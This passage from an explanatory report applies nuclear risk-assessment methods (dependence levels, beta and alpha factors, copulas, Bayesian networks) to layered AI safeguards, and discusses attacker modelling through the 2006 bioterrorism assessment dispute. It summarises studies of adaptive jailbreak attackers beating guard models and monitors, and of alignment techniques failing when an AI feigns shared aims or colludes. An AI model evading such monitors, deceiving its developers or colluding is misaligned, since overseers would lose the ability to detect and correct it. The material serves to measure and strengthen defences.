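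The most important limitation for misuse is that the actions were fixed test cases, so no attacker was adapting to the gates. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and would then have to get past only the judge. A value near 2 describes how the gates' misses overlap on those test actions, and Yang says it offers no assurance against an attacker who aims at the cases both gates miss.

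In 50 of 112 batches, the service answered requests for Claude Opus 5 with the older Opus 4.8, and the switch was usually visible only in a log field. Anyone who repeats this kind of test should record which model replied.

#### Other evidence on similar and dissimilar safeguards

Two other papers support this, though neither measured the joint miss rate of a deployed stack. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between models from the same company. The correlation was only 0.07 between a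 leading model and a small open-weight one, which anyone can download.

Adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlation among the leading models on that benchmark, and lowered it only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Something besides difficulty may therefore contribute to the correlation, but Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the small models erred, which may not reflect what is hard for a much stronger model. They don't claim to have found the cause.

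The second paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), concerns safeguards against misuse. It compares ordinary classifiers, which read the conversation, with a probe, a small detector that reads the protected model's internal activity. The probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone, and the gain was larger than from combining two classifiers. Together with Yang's rule layer, this suggests that safeguards that check different things are more likely to miss different cases. The company would still have to test its own pair, because safeguards with different mechanisms can still miss the same cases.

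### When an attacker chooses the cases

A fixed list of cases leaves out what an attacker would do next. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran automated attackers against seven safeguards. They found that, with these attackers, the question of whether two safeguards fail together splits into three questions with different answers.

1. Do the same harmful *requests* succeed against each safeguard, when the attacker can write a different prompt for each one?
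2. Does the same *prompt* get past both safeguards?
3. How often does an attacker succeed against the *whole stack*, with every safeguard running?

The identity with φ applies to single prompts that both safeguards process. An event tree for a real service needs the attack success rate against the whole stack. Experiments that attack one safeguard at a time measure only whether the same requests are vulnerable. They can't replace a measurement of φ or of the stack's success rate, because two safeguards may fail on the same request but to different prompts, each of which the other safeguard would have caught.

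The seven safeguards protected Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, against 100 harmful requests. They included text filters, probes of the model's internal activity, and a guard model, a separate AI model that classifies prompts and replies. An attack counted as a success only if the protected model gave a harmful answer.

#### Comparing φ with no safeguard at all

When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times with no safeguard in place, the requests that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in the next, with an average φ of 0.62. When they attacked each safeguard separately, φ between pairs that didn't include the guard model ran from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair of safeguards exceeded the no-safeguard average by more than 0.026, which is well within the noise, so these correlations are not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

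So the pairs overlapped about as much as two repetitions of one attack, and the experiment gives no reason to blame a particular combination of safeguards. The safeguards still aren't independent, since 0.62 is far from zero. Much of the overlap came from the requests themselves, because some were easier to get answered than others. The average correlation fell by 71% after adjusting for how often each request succeeded when no safeguard was in place, and the share due to difficulty was estimated at 83% using a statistical model.

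Those percentages don't carry over to other systems. Llama-2-7b-chat, also from 2023, refuses harmful requests more readily, and the first method gave 34% on it. The attack succeeded so rarely on that model that the comparison with repeated runs was too noisy to use.

φ was lower for pairs that included the guard model, between 0.01 and 0.11, but values that low don't establish near-independence when two safeguards miss attacks at very different rates. The guard model let through 3% of attacks and one of the text filters let through 72%, so φ for that pair can't exceed 0.11. The researchers measured φ at that maximum, which means practically every attack that got past the guard model also got past the filter.

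#### Safeguards that do nothing

When all seven safeguards processed the same 800 attack prompts, two of them had a φ of exactly 1 with each other because neither blocked any prompts. Four of the seven almost always passed along the protected model's own answer. The researchers found this by also running the prompts with no safeguard, which gave nearly the same results as these four.

An analyst should therefore include a "no safeguard" column in the test, which also prevents a mistake when multiplying success rates. With no safeguard, 26% of the attacks on Vicuna failed because the model didn't give a harmful answer. Success rates measured behind each safeguard already reflect those failures, so multiplying six of them counts the model's resistance six times. In an event tree, that resistance should have one separate branch.

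#### The whole stack and a second attacker

Because the guard model provided so much of the protection, the researchers also tested the other six safeguards without it. Multiplying the attack's success rates against each of the six would predict a combined success rate of about 0.14. When the attacker faced the safeguards one at a time, 0.47 of the requests beat all six. When the six ran together, the attack succeeded 0.57 of the time. Even the estimate that allowed for the measured overlap was therefore too low, making the safeguards look more effective than they were. The same was true of all four pairs that the researchers assembled and attacked.

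The guard model's own miss rate changed most with the attacker, rising from 0.03 against the first automated attacker to 0.19 against a second one that worked differently. The second attacker made about a thirtieth as many tries, so more tries can't explain its success. Tests of other defences with adaptive attackers have also shown that published miss rates can be far too low.

If the invented company had measured its monitor against only one kind of attacker, it could have entered a miss rate of 0.03 in its tree when 0.19 was just as defensible. That difference alone changes the result sixfold, before accounting for correlation. It would also change φ, its upper limit and the number of equivalent layers, since all three depend on the miss rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend naming the attacker and the protected model with every such figure.

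The paper's own figures need that label too. Both protected models have only seven billion parameters and were about three years old when the paper appeared, and current commercial models and safeguards may behave very differently. The scoring was also noisy. The automated grader changed its verdict on 4.7% of repeated gradings of the same response, and a human who checked 80 of its most confident verdicts agreed with 79% of them. This noise can't explain the gap between 0.03 and the attack's 0.74 success rate with no safeguard, but it makes small differences between the weaker safeguards hard to interpret.

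### Screening for shared weaknesses without data

Sometimes a safeguard can't be tested, because it is still a proposal or because the failure of interest hasn't happened yet. An analyst can still list the conditions under which each safeguard would fail and look for conditions that recur across safeguards. Dung and Mai did this for seven alignment techniques, which are meant to make AI systems behave as intended. They judged each technique against seven general failure modes, such as an AI system pretending to share its developers' aims or AI systems colluding.

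Three techniques shared almost all their failure modes: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. All three depend on similar training and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it. They are also among the easiest techniques to add to current models.

Some other techniques looked complementary. In AI debate, two systems argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judged that debate could expose a deceptive system but could fail if the debaters colluded, and that the reverse held for representation engineering. But six of the seven techniques, including these two, could fail if a system behaved well in training and badly in new situations. The exception was Scientist AI, a proposed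 system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

These marks are judgements that other experts could easily make differently, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and not exhaustive. For iterated amplification, in which a human splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems and trains on the results, they write that deception and collusion may be problems, but their summary table marks the technique as safe from both. The ticks and crosses also don't show how likely each failure mode is, so two techniques that share five unlikely weaknesses may be a better combination than two that share one likely weakness.

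The invented company could do the same exercise in an afternoon, with its three safeguards in the rows and possible causes of failure in the columns: an obscure dialect, a gap in the training data, and a stolen account. The first two would probably affect both the classifier and the monitor, while only the third would affect the screening. The table would help the company choose which requests to include when it tests the classifier and the monitor together, but the company couldn't use it to calculate φ or a branch probability.

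## Putting shared failure into the branch probabilities

When two safeguards miss some of the same cases, an analyst has to account for that overlap in the branch probability. Reactor engineers have developed several ways to do this, which differ mainly in how much data they need. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) discusses two more tools that AI risk models could use, Bayesian networks and copulas.

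The invented AI service makes it easy to compare the options. It faces 200 attempts a year, the account screening misses 0.2 of them, and an attempt that gets through causes harm with probability 0.05. If the screening's misses are independent of the other two safeguards' misses, then

harmful events per year = 200 × 0.2 × 0.05 × (joint miss rate of classifier and monitor) = 2 × (joint miss rate)

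The classifier and the monitor each have a miss rate of 0.1. If their misses are independent too, the joint miss rate is 0.01 and the result is the original 0.02 events a year. All figures for the company are invented.

### Bounds when there are no joint data

The range of 0 to 1.0 harmful events a year, which is all that the company's stand-alone miss rates can support, comes from limits that apply to any three safeguards:

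max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2) ≤ joint miss rate of all three ≤ min(p₁, p₂, p₃)

With the company's rates, the sum on the left is negative, so the joint miss rate lies between 0 and 0.1.

An analyst can raise the lower end without data by arguing that earlier misses never make a later safeguard less likely to miss. If so, the joint rate can't fall below the independent product, and the range becomes 0.02 to 1.0. That claim is plausible for two models that read the same text, but less so for safeguards chosen because they miss different cases.

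Bounds are enough when the whole range leads to the same decision. If the company can tolerate one harmful event a year, it doesn't need a more precise estimate. But a range that starts at zero can't show that the service is too dangerous. The range is also valid only if the stand-alone rates are right for the people who attack the service. If those rates are too low, the true figure could be above 1.0.

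### Dependence levels from human-reliability analysis

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem when they modelled operators, who may get two tasks in a row wrong because they misread the situation. In 1983 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a handbook on human error, NUREG/CR-1278, which defines five levels of dependence between one failure and the next. Each level has a formula for the probability that the second task fails given that the first has failed, based on k, the probability that the second task fails when the two are independent. The table treats the classifier as the first task and the monitor as the second.

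| Level | Formula | Monitor's miss rate after a classifier miss | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.029 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.229 | 0.046 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Each of the five formulas is a weighted average of 1 and k, a + (1 − a)k, where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. When two safeguards have the same miss rate, a equals φ, the correlation between their misses, so choosing "moderate" means assuming a correlation of about 0.14.

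To choose a level, analysts ask how much the two tasks have in common. The factors in the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) include whether the same crew does both, how close together they are in time and place, and whether any new signal would prompt the crew to reconsider. A company could ask similar questions about its safeguards, such as whether they share training data. However, even for reactors, there is little support for the way these answers are turned into a weight. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for its weights and recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

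Yang and Park estimated the weight from an experiment in which students operated a simulated reactor. Their formula needs only k and two counts. If the first task failed w times and both tasks failed m times, then

a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

The eight pairs of actions in their worked examples have weights from 20% to 100%. Each weight is estimated from one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and they had to take k from another method, so the individual weights are unreliable. The formula would work just as well on a company's test results.

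The dependence levels are defensible as a sensitivity test until joint data exist. If the difference between 0.029 and 0.11 events a year would change a decision, the company needs a joint test, because debating whether dependence is "low" or "high" won't settle which figure is right.

In a newer NRC method, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the context of the next one, then recalculates the second probability in that context. This approach is better for safeguards too. If the classifier missed a request because it was in an obscure dialect, the analyst needs the monitor's miss rate for requests in that dialect.

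### Minimum joint probabilities

The NRC's 2005 nuclear guidance also suggested that the joint probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not go below about 0.00001 without justification. The NRC reasoned that analysts usually leave out some shared causes, such as an operator's heart attack, and can rarely defend the claim that no such cause could occur.

Many analysts took this floor as an absolute limit. The NRC has since explained that it was meant to make them consider dependence, and that they may use a lower value if they have a good basis for assuming little or no dependence.

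In *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for the electricity industry, recommends a floor of 0.00001 for low dependence and 0.000001 for very low dependence. It recommends no floor if the failures meet its criteria for independence, for example because they concern different safety functions and the crew succeeded at another task between them. EPRI surveyed six utilities and found that practice varied widely, with some using no joint floor.

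EPRI describes a floor as a placeholder for causes that nobody has thought of. It acknowledges that the floor's value comes from judgement, and that in a plant with many backup systems the floor can become one of the largest contributors to the estimated risk. It also acknowledges that a floor gives engineers nothing to fix, because the cause is unknown. EPRI therefore suggests finding the floor at which a decision would change, then debating whether that value is reasonable.

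A floor of 0.00001 would make no difference to the invented service, whose joint miss rate is 0.002 even under independence. For Dung and Mai's ten techniques, which each fail with probability 0.1, it would raise the joint failure probability from one in ten billion under independence to one in a hundred thousand. But the floor is based on judgements about trained reactor crews, and an AI company would have to justify its own.

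Suppose the company finds in its logs that a faulty update switched off all three safeguards for nine hours last year, or about 0.1% of the year. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, this cause adds 200 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.01 harmful events a year, half the original tree's estimate. The company should give a known cause like this its own branch and keep the floor for causes it doesn't know about.

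### Beta and alpha factors

For equipment, engineers often divide a component's failures by whether other components share them. The beta factor, β, is the share of failures due to a common cause that disables every component in the group. The model treats the rest as independent. For two safeguards with the same miss rate p,

joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.01 + 0.0081 = 0.0181, or 0.036 harmful events a year. Adding more safeguards to the group doesn't change the first term, so at least 1% of cases would still get past any number of similar classifiers. As with φ, the correction matters more when the safeguards are more reliable.

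The NRC considers the beta factor useful when common-cause data are limited or a simple approach is enough. Its weakness is that it treats every shared failure as a failure of the whole group, although some causes affect only two components out of three. The alpha-factor model, which the NRC uses in its own reactor models, separates these cases:

αₖ = (failure events in which exactly k components fail) / (all failure events)

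For three similar components that engineers test at staggered times, each with failure probability p, the probability that all three fail is

(α₁p)³ + (3/2)(α₁p)(α₂p) + α₃p

The terms cover three separate failures, one separate failure plus one shared by the other two, and one failure shared by all three. Suppose the company ran three similar classifiers that each missed 0.1 of cases, with α₁ = 0.9, α₂ = 0.06 and α₃ = 0.04. The formula gives a joint miss rate of 0.0055. A beta factor of 0.1, which treats every shared failure as a failure of all three, gives 0.0107.

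#### What the reactor data show

Idaho National Laboratory estimates alpha factors for the NRC from reactor operating records. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives estimates from data through 2020. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard estimates with newer ones that distinguish between causes and between types of equipment.

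For a pair of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the standard α₂ is 0.0107, so about one failure event in a hundred disables both. If only failures with one kind of cause are counted, α₂ is 0.0152 for design, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0347 for environmental conditions such as heat or vibration. Estimates also vary by equipment. Before analysts add data on specific components, the initial estimates for valves are 20–100% higher than the generic ones, and those for pumps are 40–70% lower.

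An AI company can't use these figures because they describe how pumps and valves fail in reactors. Engineers are cautious about applying them even to other reactor equipment. The NRC notes a concern that factors estimated within one reactor unit may overstate shared failures between units on the same site.

The AI data available so far suggest a much larger factor. Reproducing the joint miss rate of the two model judges in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* requires a β of about 0.46. That is about forty times the pump figure of 0.0107 (for a group of two, α₂ plays the same role as β). If the invented company used the pump figure, its tree would appear to allow for common causes, but its estimate would rise only from 0.020 to 0.022 events a year.

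Beta and alpha factors are defensible for safeguards if the company estimates them from its own joint tests and the safeguards have similar miss rates. The beta-factor and alpha-factor models both assume that every component in a group is equally reliable, so the account screening, with its miss rate of 0.2, doesn't belong in a group with the other two. Data should be easier to get for safeguards than for reactors, because a company can run thousands of test requests at any time. Recorded common-cause events at reactors fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020.

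### Using a measured correlation

In the company's earlier test, the classifier and the monitor both missed the same 68 of 1,000 requests, which gave a φ of 0.64. Suppose the company then retrains the monitor on separate data and repeats the test. Each safeguard still misses 100 requests, but now only about 49 are the same, so φ has fallen to 0.43. The joint miss rate is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.43 × 0.09 = 0.0487

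and the harm is 2 × 0.0487 = 0.097 events a year, almost five times the original 0.02. In the tree, the monitor's branch probability changes from 0.1 to 0.487, its miss rate among requests that the classifier has already missed.

With 49 joint misses in 1,000 requests, the 95% interval for the joint miss rate is about 3.7% to 6.4%, which gives 0.075 to 0.13 harmful events a year. This still assumes the screening's misses are independent of the other two safeguards' misses. Without that assumption, the range for all three safeguards is 0 to 0.49 events a year (200 × 0.0487 × 0.05), so testing two of them has halved the original range.

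A measured correlation is the best of these options when the attempts in the tree resemble the test requests. It doesn't show what would happen if the mix of requests changed, because φ measures the size of the overlap but not its cause.

### Modelling the shared cause

A Bayesian network can include the cause itself. Its arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a table of conditional probabilities. In the simplest version for the invented service, one arrow runs from "the request is hard" to a miss by the classifier, and another runs from it to a miss by the monitor.

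Suppose again that 10% of requests are hard, and that misses are independent among the hard requests and among the rest. If each safeguard misses 0.69 of the hard requests and 0.034 of the others (about 0.1 overall), the joint miss rate is

0.1 × 0.69² + 0.9 × 0.034² ≈ 0.0487

This matches the measured result. The network can also connect the account screening to the other two safeguards. Suppose people who beat the screening are better at writing hard requests, so that 20% of their requests are hard. The joint miss rate of the classifier and the monitor becomes 0.2 × 0.69² + 0.8 × 0.034² ≈ 0.096, and the rate of harm roughly doubles to 0.19 events a year. Testing the classifier and the monitor on ordinary requests would not reveal this increase.

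The network needs more data than a single φ does. The company has to decide what counts as a hard request before it sees which requests the safeguards miss, and then measure the miss rates separately for hard requests and for the rest. It should also check that the safeguards' misses are uncorrelated within each group. If they aren't, the model has left out another shared cause.

Ma and colleagues recommend explicitly modelling digital systems in reactors when one system's failure would affect several others. Similarly, if the company's classifier and monitor ran on the same server, a server outage would need its own node.

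Nuclear analysts are starting to treat human error this way too. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds an event to the model for each human failure shared by a group of actions, such as a crew misjudging the situation. That event alone makes every action in the group fail. Older methods can require analysts to assess tens of thousands of combinations of failures, whereas in this one they start from the shared causes and must describe how each would make the actions fail.

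If the actions' probabilities of misjudgement are within a factor of ten of each other and describe the same kind of mistake, the shared event gets the lowest of them. As with the upper bound, this is because a shared cause can't be more common than the rarest failure it explains. The method also includes a separate floor event for causes it doesn't otherwise capture. In April 2026, reviewers found no fundamental flaws but asked for better documentation of how analysts identify the groups.

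### Copulas

Kryś raised copulas as a way to link a risk model's inputs. A copula gives the probability C(u, v) that one quantity falls in the lowest fraction u of its distribution while another falls in the lowest fraction v of its own. If the two quantities are independent, C(u, v) = uv.

A copula is useful when safeguards produce scores. Suppose the classifier and the monitor each give a request a danger score and let it through if the score is below a threshold. A copula fitted to pairs of scores can estimate the joint miss rate at thresholds that the company hasn't tried.

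The joint miss rate predicted for new thresholds depends on which copula the analyst chooses. Suppose the company tightens both thresholds until each safeguard misses only 1% of harmful requests. A normal copula, which is based on the bell curve, predicts a joint miss rate of about 0.0029 when fitted to the rate of 0.0487 at the old thresholds. Another copula, in which the two scores have the same rank for 43% of requests and unrelated ranks for the rest, also matches 0.0487 at the old thresholds but predicts 0.0044 at the new ones. If the safeguards missed requests independently, the rate would be 0.0001.

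The company can't tell from the old joint miss rate which copula is right, so it should test again at the new thresholds. A copula is defensible if the company has many pairs of scores and has checked the fit among the lowest scores, where the misses occur. For a single branch with fixed thresholds, a copula adds nothing to φ, because the analyst has already measured the joint miss rate it would reproduce.

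### Shared uncertainty about a rate

The methods above mostly deal with misses that coincide on particular requests. A separate problem arises when the company doesn't know the miss rates themselves and the same doubt affects both. Suppose the two rates are either both 0.02 or both 0.18, with equal probability, depending on whether real requests resemble those in an old test. Each rate has a mean of 0.1. Even if the misses are independent in both situations, the mean joint miss rate is

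(0.02² + 0.18²) / 2 = 0.0164

instead of 0.01, and the mean harm is 0.033 events a year. The difference of 0.0064 is the variance of the uncertain rate, just as variation in difficulty raised the joint miss rate in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

The formulas are alike, but the two situations call for different responses. Requests that are hard for both safeguards will keep arriving, and a joint test can detect them as overlapping misses. More testing measures that overlap more precisely, but reducing it takes a better or different safeguard. An uncertain miss rate, by contrast, has one true value that applies to all requests. A joint test on real requests would find no correlation in this example, but it would quickly show which value is right, because each safeguard would miss either about 2 or about 18 of 100 requests. Until then, the company should report both possible results, 0.0008 and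 0.065 events a year, rather than their mean, which matches neither.

In an example from the NRC's 2005 guide, distracting alarms occur in about half of accidents and make an operator's error much more likely. The guide averages the error probabilities with and without the alarms, which is correct for a single action. Multiplying two such averages, however, would understate the probability of errors in two actions during the same accident. If the error probability were 0.01 without the alarms and 0.1 with them (invented values), the product of the averages would be 0.003, but the true joint probability would be 0.005 even if the errors were otherwise independent.

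Both kinds of dependence can occur together. If φ is 0.43 whichever pair of miss rates is right, the mean harm is 0.105 events a year. An analyst who includes both has to avoid counting the same variation twice. For example, pooling equal numbers of requests from a month when both miss rates were 0.02 and a month when both were 0.18 would produce a φ of 0.07, even if the misses were independent within each month. Adding uncertainty about the monthly rate to a model that already uses this φ would count the difference between the months twice.

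### What a reviewer should reject

An analyst can catch some mistakes with simple arithmetic. A safeguard's miss rate after an earlier safeguard has missed can't exceed its overall miss rate divided by the earlier safeguard's overall miss rate. For the classifier after the account screening, the limit is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. An analyst who assumes "high" dependence between them would enter 0.55, which contradicts the miss rates the company measured.

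A reviewer should also reject:

- zero dependence as a default when the company has only stand-alone miss rates;
- a dependence level with no written reason, or with no results for the neighbouring levels;
- a beta or alpha factor from equipment, unless joint tests of the safeguards support it;
- a floor that stands in for an analysis of known shared causes;
- a Bayesian network or copula whose parameters nobody has compared with joint data, if the author presents its output as an estimate and not as a what-if calculation.

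## Modelling an attacker who chooses between routes

The methods for handling shared failure all take the stream of attempts as given. But an attacker who can see the safeguards may take a route that avoids them, which changes the stream. Risk analysts argued for several years about how to model this after the US government used an event tree to assess the risk of bioterrorism.

### The dispute over the 2006 bioterrorism assessment

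In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a Biological Threat Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, by the number of deaths terrorists could be expected to cause with them. A National Research Council committee reviewed the methods at DHS's request.

The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* (2008) describes the assessment's 17-stage event tree. The tree started with how often terrorists try to attack and went on to their choice of target, agent and production method. DHS had taken the approach from reactor safety. In an August 2006 briefing, which DHS (2008) later attached to its reply, a scientist who worked on the assessment called the move from reactor accidents to bioterrorism "in general straightforward".

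Terrorists decide what happens at 12 of the event tree's 17 stages. At the other five, the defender may intercept or detect the attack. Experts assigned probabilities at every stage, so the tree treated a terrorist's decision as a random event, like the failure of a pump.

The committee's main objection was that these probabilities didn't depend on how much harm each choice would do. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the estimated death toll would change, but the assessment's probability that terrorists would choose that agent would not. Nor would that probability change if terrorists learned of a new vaccine stockpile and switched to another agent. For decisions this complex, the National Research Council concluded, the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It advised DHS to explore other models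 in addition to event trees, and not to base decisions on the 2006 assessment until the department had corrected the problems.

### Models in which the attacker decides

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) describes several alternatives, of which the decision tree is closest to an event tree. Wherever terrorists make a choice, the analyst replaces the chance node with a decision node, calculates the expected damage from each option, and assumes that the terrorists choose the most damaging one. Random events and the defender's actions keep their probabilities, because terrorists are uncertain about both. The committee's version leaves out how often terrorists attack, so it gives the expected damage per attack rather than per year.

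The second alternative adds the defender's decisions. Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to the review, describe a model with three moves. The defender makes investments too large to hide, the attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever the investments have made available. The defender wants the investment that gives

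the minimum over defences of the maximum over attacks of the minimum over responses of expected damage

Their small example has three possible attacks and six defences. Four of the defences are enough to show how the example works before any emergency response.

| Defence | Cost | Damage from attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option 1 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
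| Option 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Options 1 and 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

An attacker who sees that the defender has chosen option 1 will choose attack 1 and still do 10 units of damage. An analyst who gave each attack a fixed probability of one third would wrongly expect option 1 to cut the damage from 10 to 7.3.

Emergency response lowers the worst case for option 2 from 8 to 6.5. The defender has to divide the response between attacks 2 and 3 without knowing which is coming, and the attacker's best plan is to choose each with probability 0.5. This probability is an output of the model, as the committee wanted.

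The committee also describes a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The model repeats the calculation with many randomly drawn damage estimates and counts how often each choice comes out best. This helps analysts notice an attack that is almost as bad as the worst one.

Finally, the committee recommends red teaming, a fairly cheap way to find what the defenders have overlooked. It doesn't show how to divide money between defences. Red teaming complements the other models because a decision node can include only the options somebody has thought of.

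### How a fixed attack probability can favour the wrong defence

Brown and Cox (2011) give a simple example in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Brown had served on the committee and helped write the appendix on defence investments. In the example, an attacker can carry out attack A or attack B, but not both. Both sides believe that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. Without any defence, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can concentrate on one attack, which cuts that attack's death toll to 100,000, or split the defence between them, which cuts the toll of either attack to 200,000.

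If the attacker can't learn anything more, B is the better bet, so the defender should concentrate on B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. With probability 0.6 it will, and the attacker carries out B, certain to succeed. With probability 0.4 it won't, and the attacker tries A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. The expected number of lives saved is then

- 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 if the defender concentrates on B;
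- 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 if the defender splits the defence.

The attacker's research affects two branch probabilities. The probability that the attacker chooses B falls from 1 to 0.6, and the probability that B succeeds, given that the attacker chooses it, rises from 0.6 to 1. An analyst who changed only the first would expect 480,000 deaths without any defence, when the right figure is 720,000. With both corrected, an ordinary event tree gives the right answer without a decision node. But to find those probabilities, the analyst has to work out what the attacker could learn and what they would do next.

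Often the defender doesn't know what the attacker can learn. Brown and Cox suggest using a set of possible probabilities in that case. The probability that the attacker chooses A is 0 if the attacker can't learn anything useful and 0.4 if the attacker can check B. It is 0.3 if the attacker can check both and prefers A when both would work. The defender chooses the action with the lowest maximum loss over the whole set. Their numbers lead to these expected deaths:

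| Defence | Attacker learns nothing useful | Attacker can check B | Attacker can check both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Concentrate on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the defence has the lowest maximum, at 144,000. But if the attacker learns nothing useful, splitting leads to 60,000 more deaths than concentrating on B.

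In Brown and Cox's example, better information helps the attacker. An attacker who can check both attacks succeeds with probability 0.72, compared with 0.6 for one who learns nothing. Brown and Cox say that the risk is lowest when the attacker can check both, since an attacker who finds that neither would work doesn't attack. Checking reduces the probability of an attack from 1 to 0.72, but every attack that goes ahead then succeeds.

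#### Estimates that change the attack

An attacker who reads the defender's risk assessment can make it wrong. Brown and Cox imagine an assessment that ranks five attacks by how likely they are. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they are probably too difficult. That leaves the middle attack, so the ranking turns out wrong because the attacker read it. A different attacker, with no idea what will work, might attempt whichever attack the assessment rates as most likely to succeed. The assessment would then be right only because the attacker followed it, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

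Keeping the assessment secret would prevent both problems, but it wouldn't help in the example with A and B, where the attacker never needs to see the defender's analysis.

Past success rates can also lead defenders to strengthen the wrong defence. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, 46% of A attacks succeeded and only 11% of B attacks did, even though B was the easier attack for both skilled and ordinary attackers. Skilled attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. A had the higher overall rate because skilled attackers had nearly always used it, while ordinary attackers had mostly used B. If a stronger defence against A pushed everyone to B and each group's success rate with B stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%.

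An AI company could make the same mistake by comparing how often attempts succeed through different products, if more capable attackers prefer one of them.

### The case for keeping attack probabilities

DHS (2008) replied to a draft of the review and denied ignoring the fact that terrorists are intelligent. Intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their estimates, so a probability of 0.3 for some choice could already reflect the reasons terrorists might have for making it. According to DHS, one committee member had agreed at a 2007 meeting that this was entirely possible.

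DHS also thought the committee's own models made terrorists too clever, because an attacker can pick the most damaging option only by knowing which one it is. Biological attacks involve many steps, and it is often hard to tell how an early choice will affect the number of deaths. The US government had spent a decade building models of the consequences and still couldn't always predict them. Terrorists act on the consequences they expect, so a realistic decision model would need data on their beliefs, and DHS said no such data existed. Their aims may also be too complicated to reduce to a single number.

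DHS supported its case with a simpler analysis, run alongside the event tree, that confirmed 75–80% of the rankings. It also attached a poll of seven risk experts to its reply. Five agreed that event trees are useful for terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to add other methods. Neither result settles much, because two analyses from the same department can share a mistake, and the experts answered a general question without necessarily knowing the 2006 assessment. The committee's final report also recommended other models in addition to event trees, so the two sides were closer on the general question than their tone suggests.

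Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) made a fuller case in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. (Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS.) They accept that terrorists adapt. They would estimate the probability of each attack given the present defences and what analysts know about terrorists' aims and abilities, then re-estimate it when the defences change. In their view, every probability is conditional on current knowledge, whether it concerns a machine or a terrorist. They would often show the new estimate beside the old one, because it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence.

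They also argue that numbers prevent misunderstandings. In 1951, US intelligence officials described an attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, meant odds of 65 to 35, but the State Department had understood the odds to be much lower. When Kent asked the other officials what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Ezell and colleagues point out that a tree can treat the attacker's choices, the defender's, both, or neither as decisions. They see advantages and disadvantages in all four versions and don't consider any the correct one.

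In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered a letter in which Ezell called it obvious that analysts consider what terrorists know. They replied that analysts can't take account of information that terrorists have and analysts lack. Ezell had also complained that toy examples don't prove a method would work on a real problem. Brown and Cox answered that one small example is enough to disprove a general claim.

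They are right about that, and the example with A and B shows that a fixed attack probability can lead to the wrong defence, though not how often this happens. Brown and Cox themselves give a version in which the attacker's research changes the odds too little to affect the choice, and in that version the conventional advice is correct.

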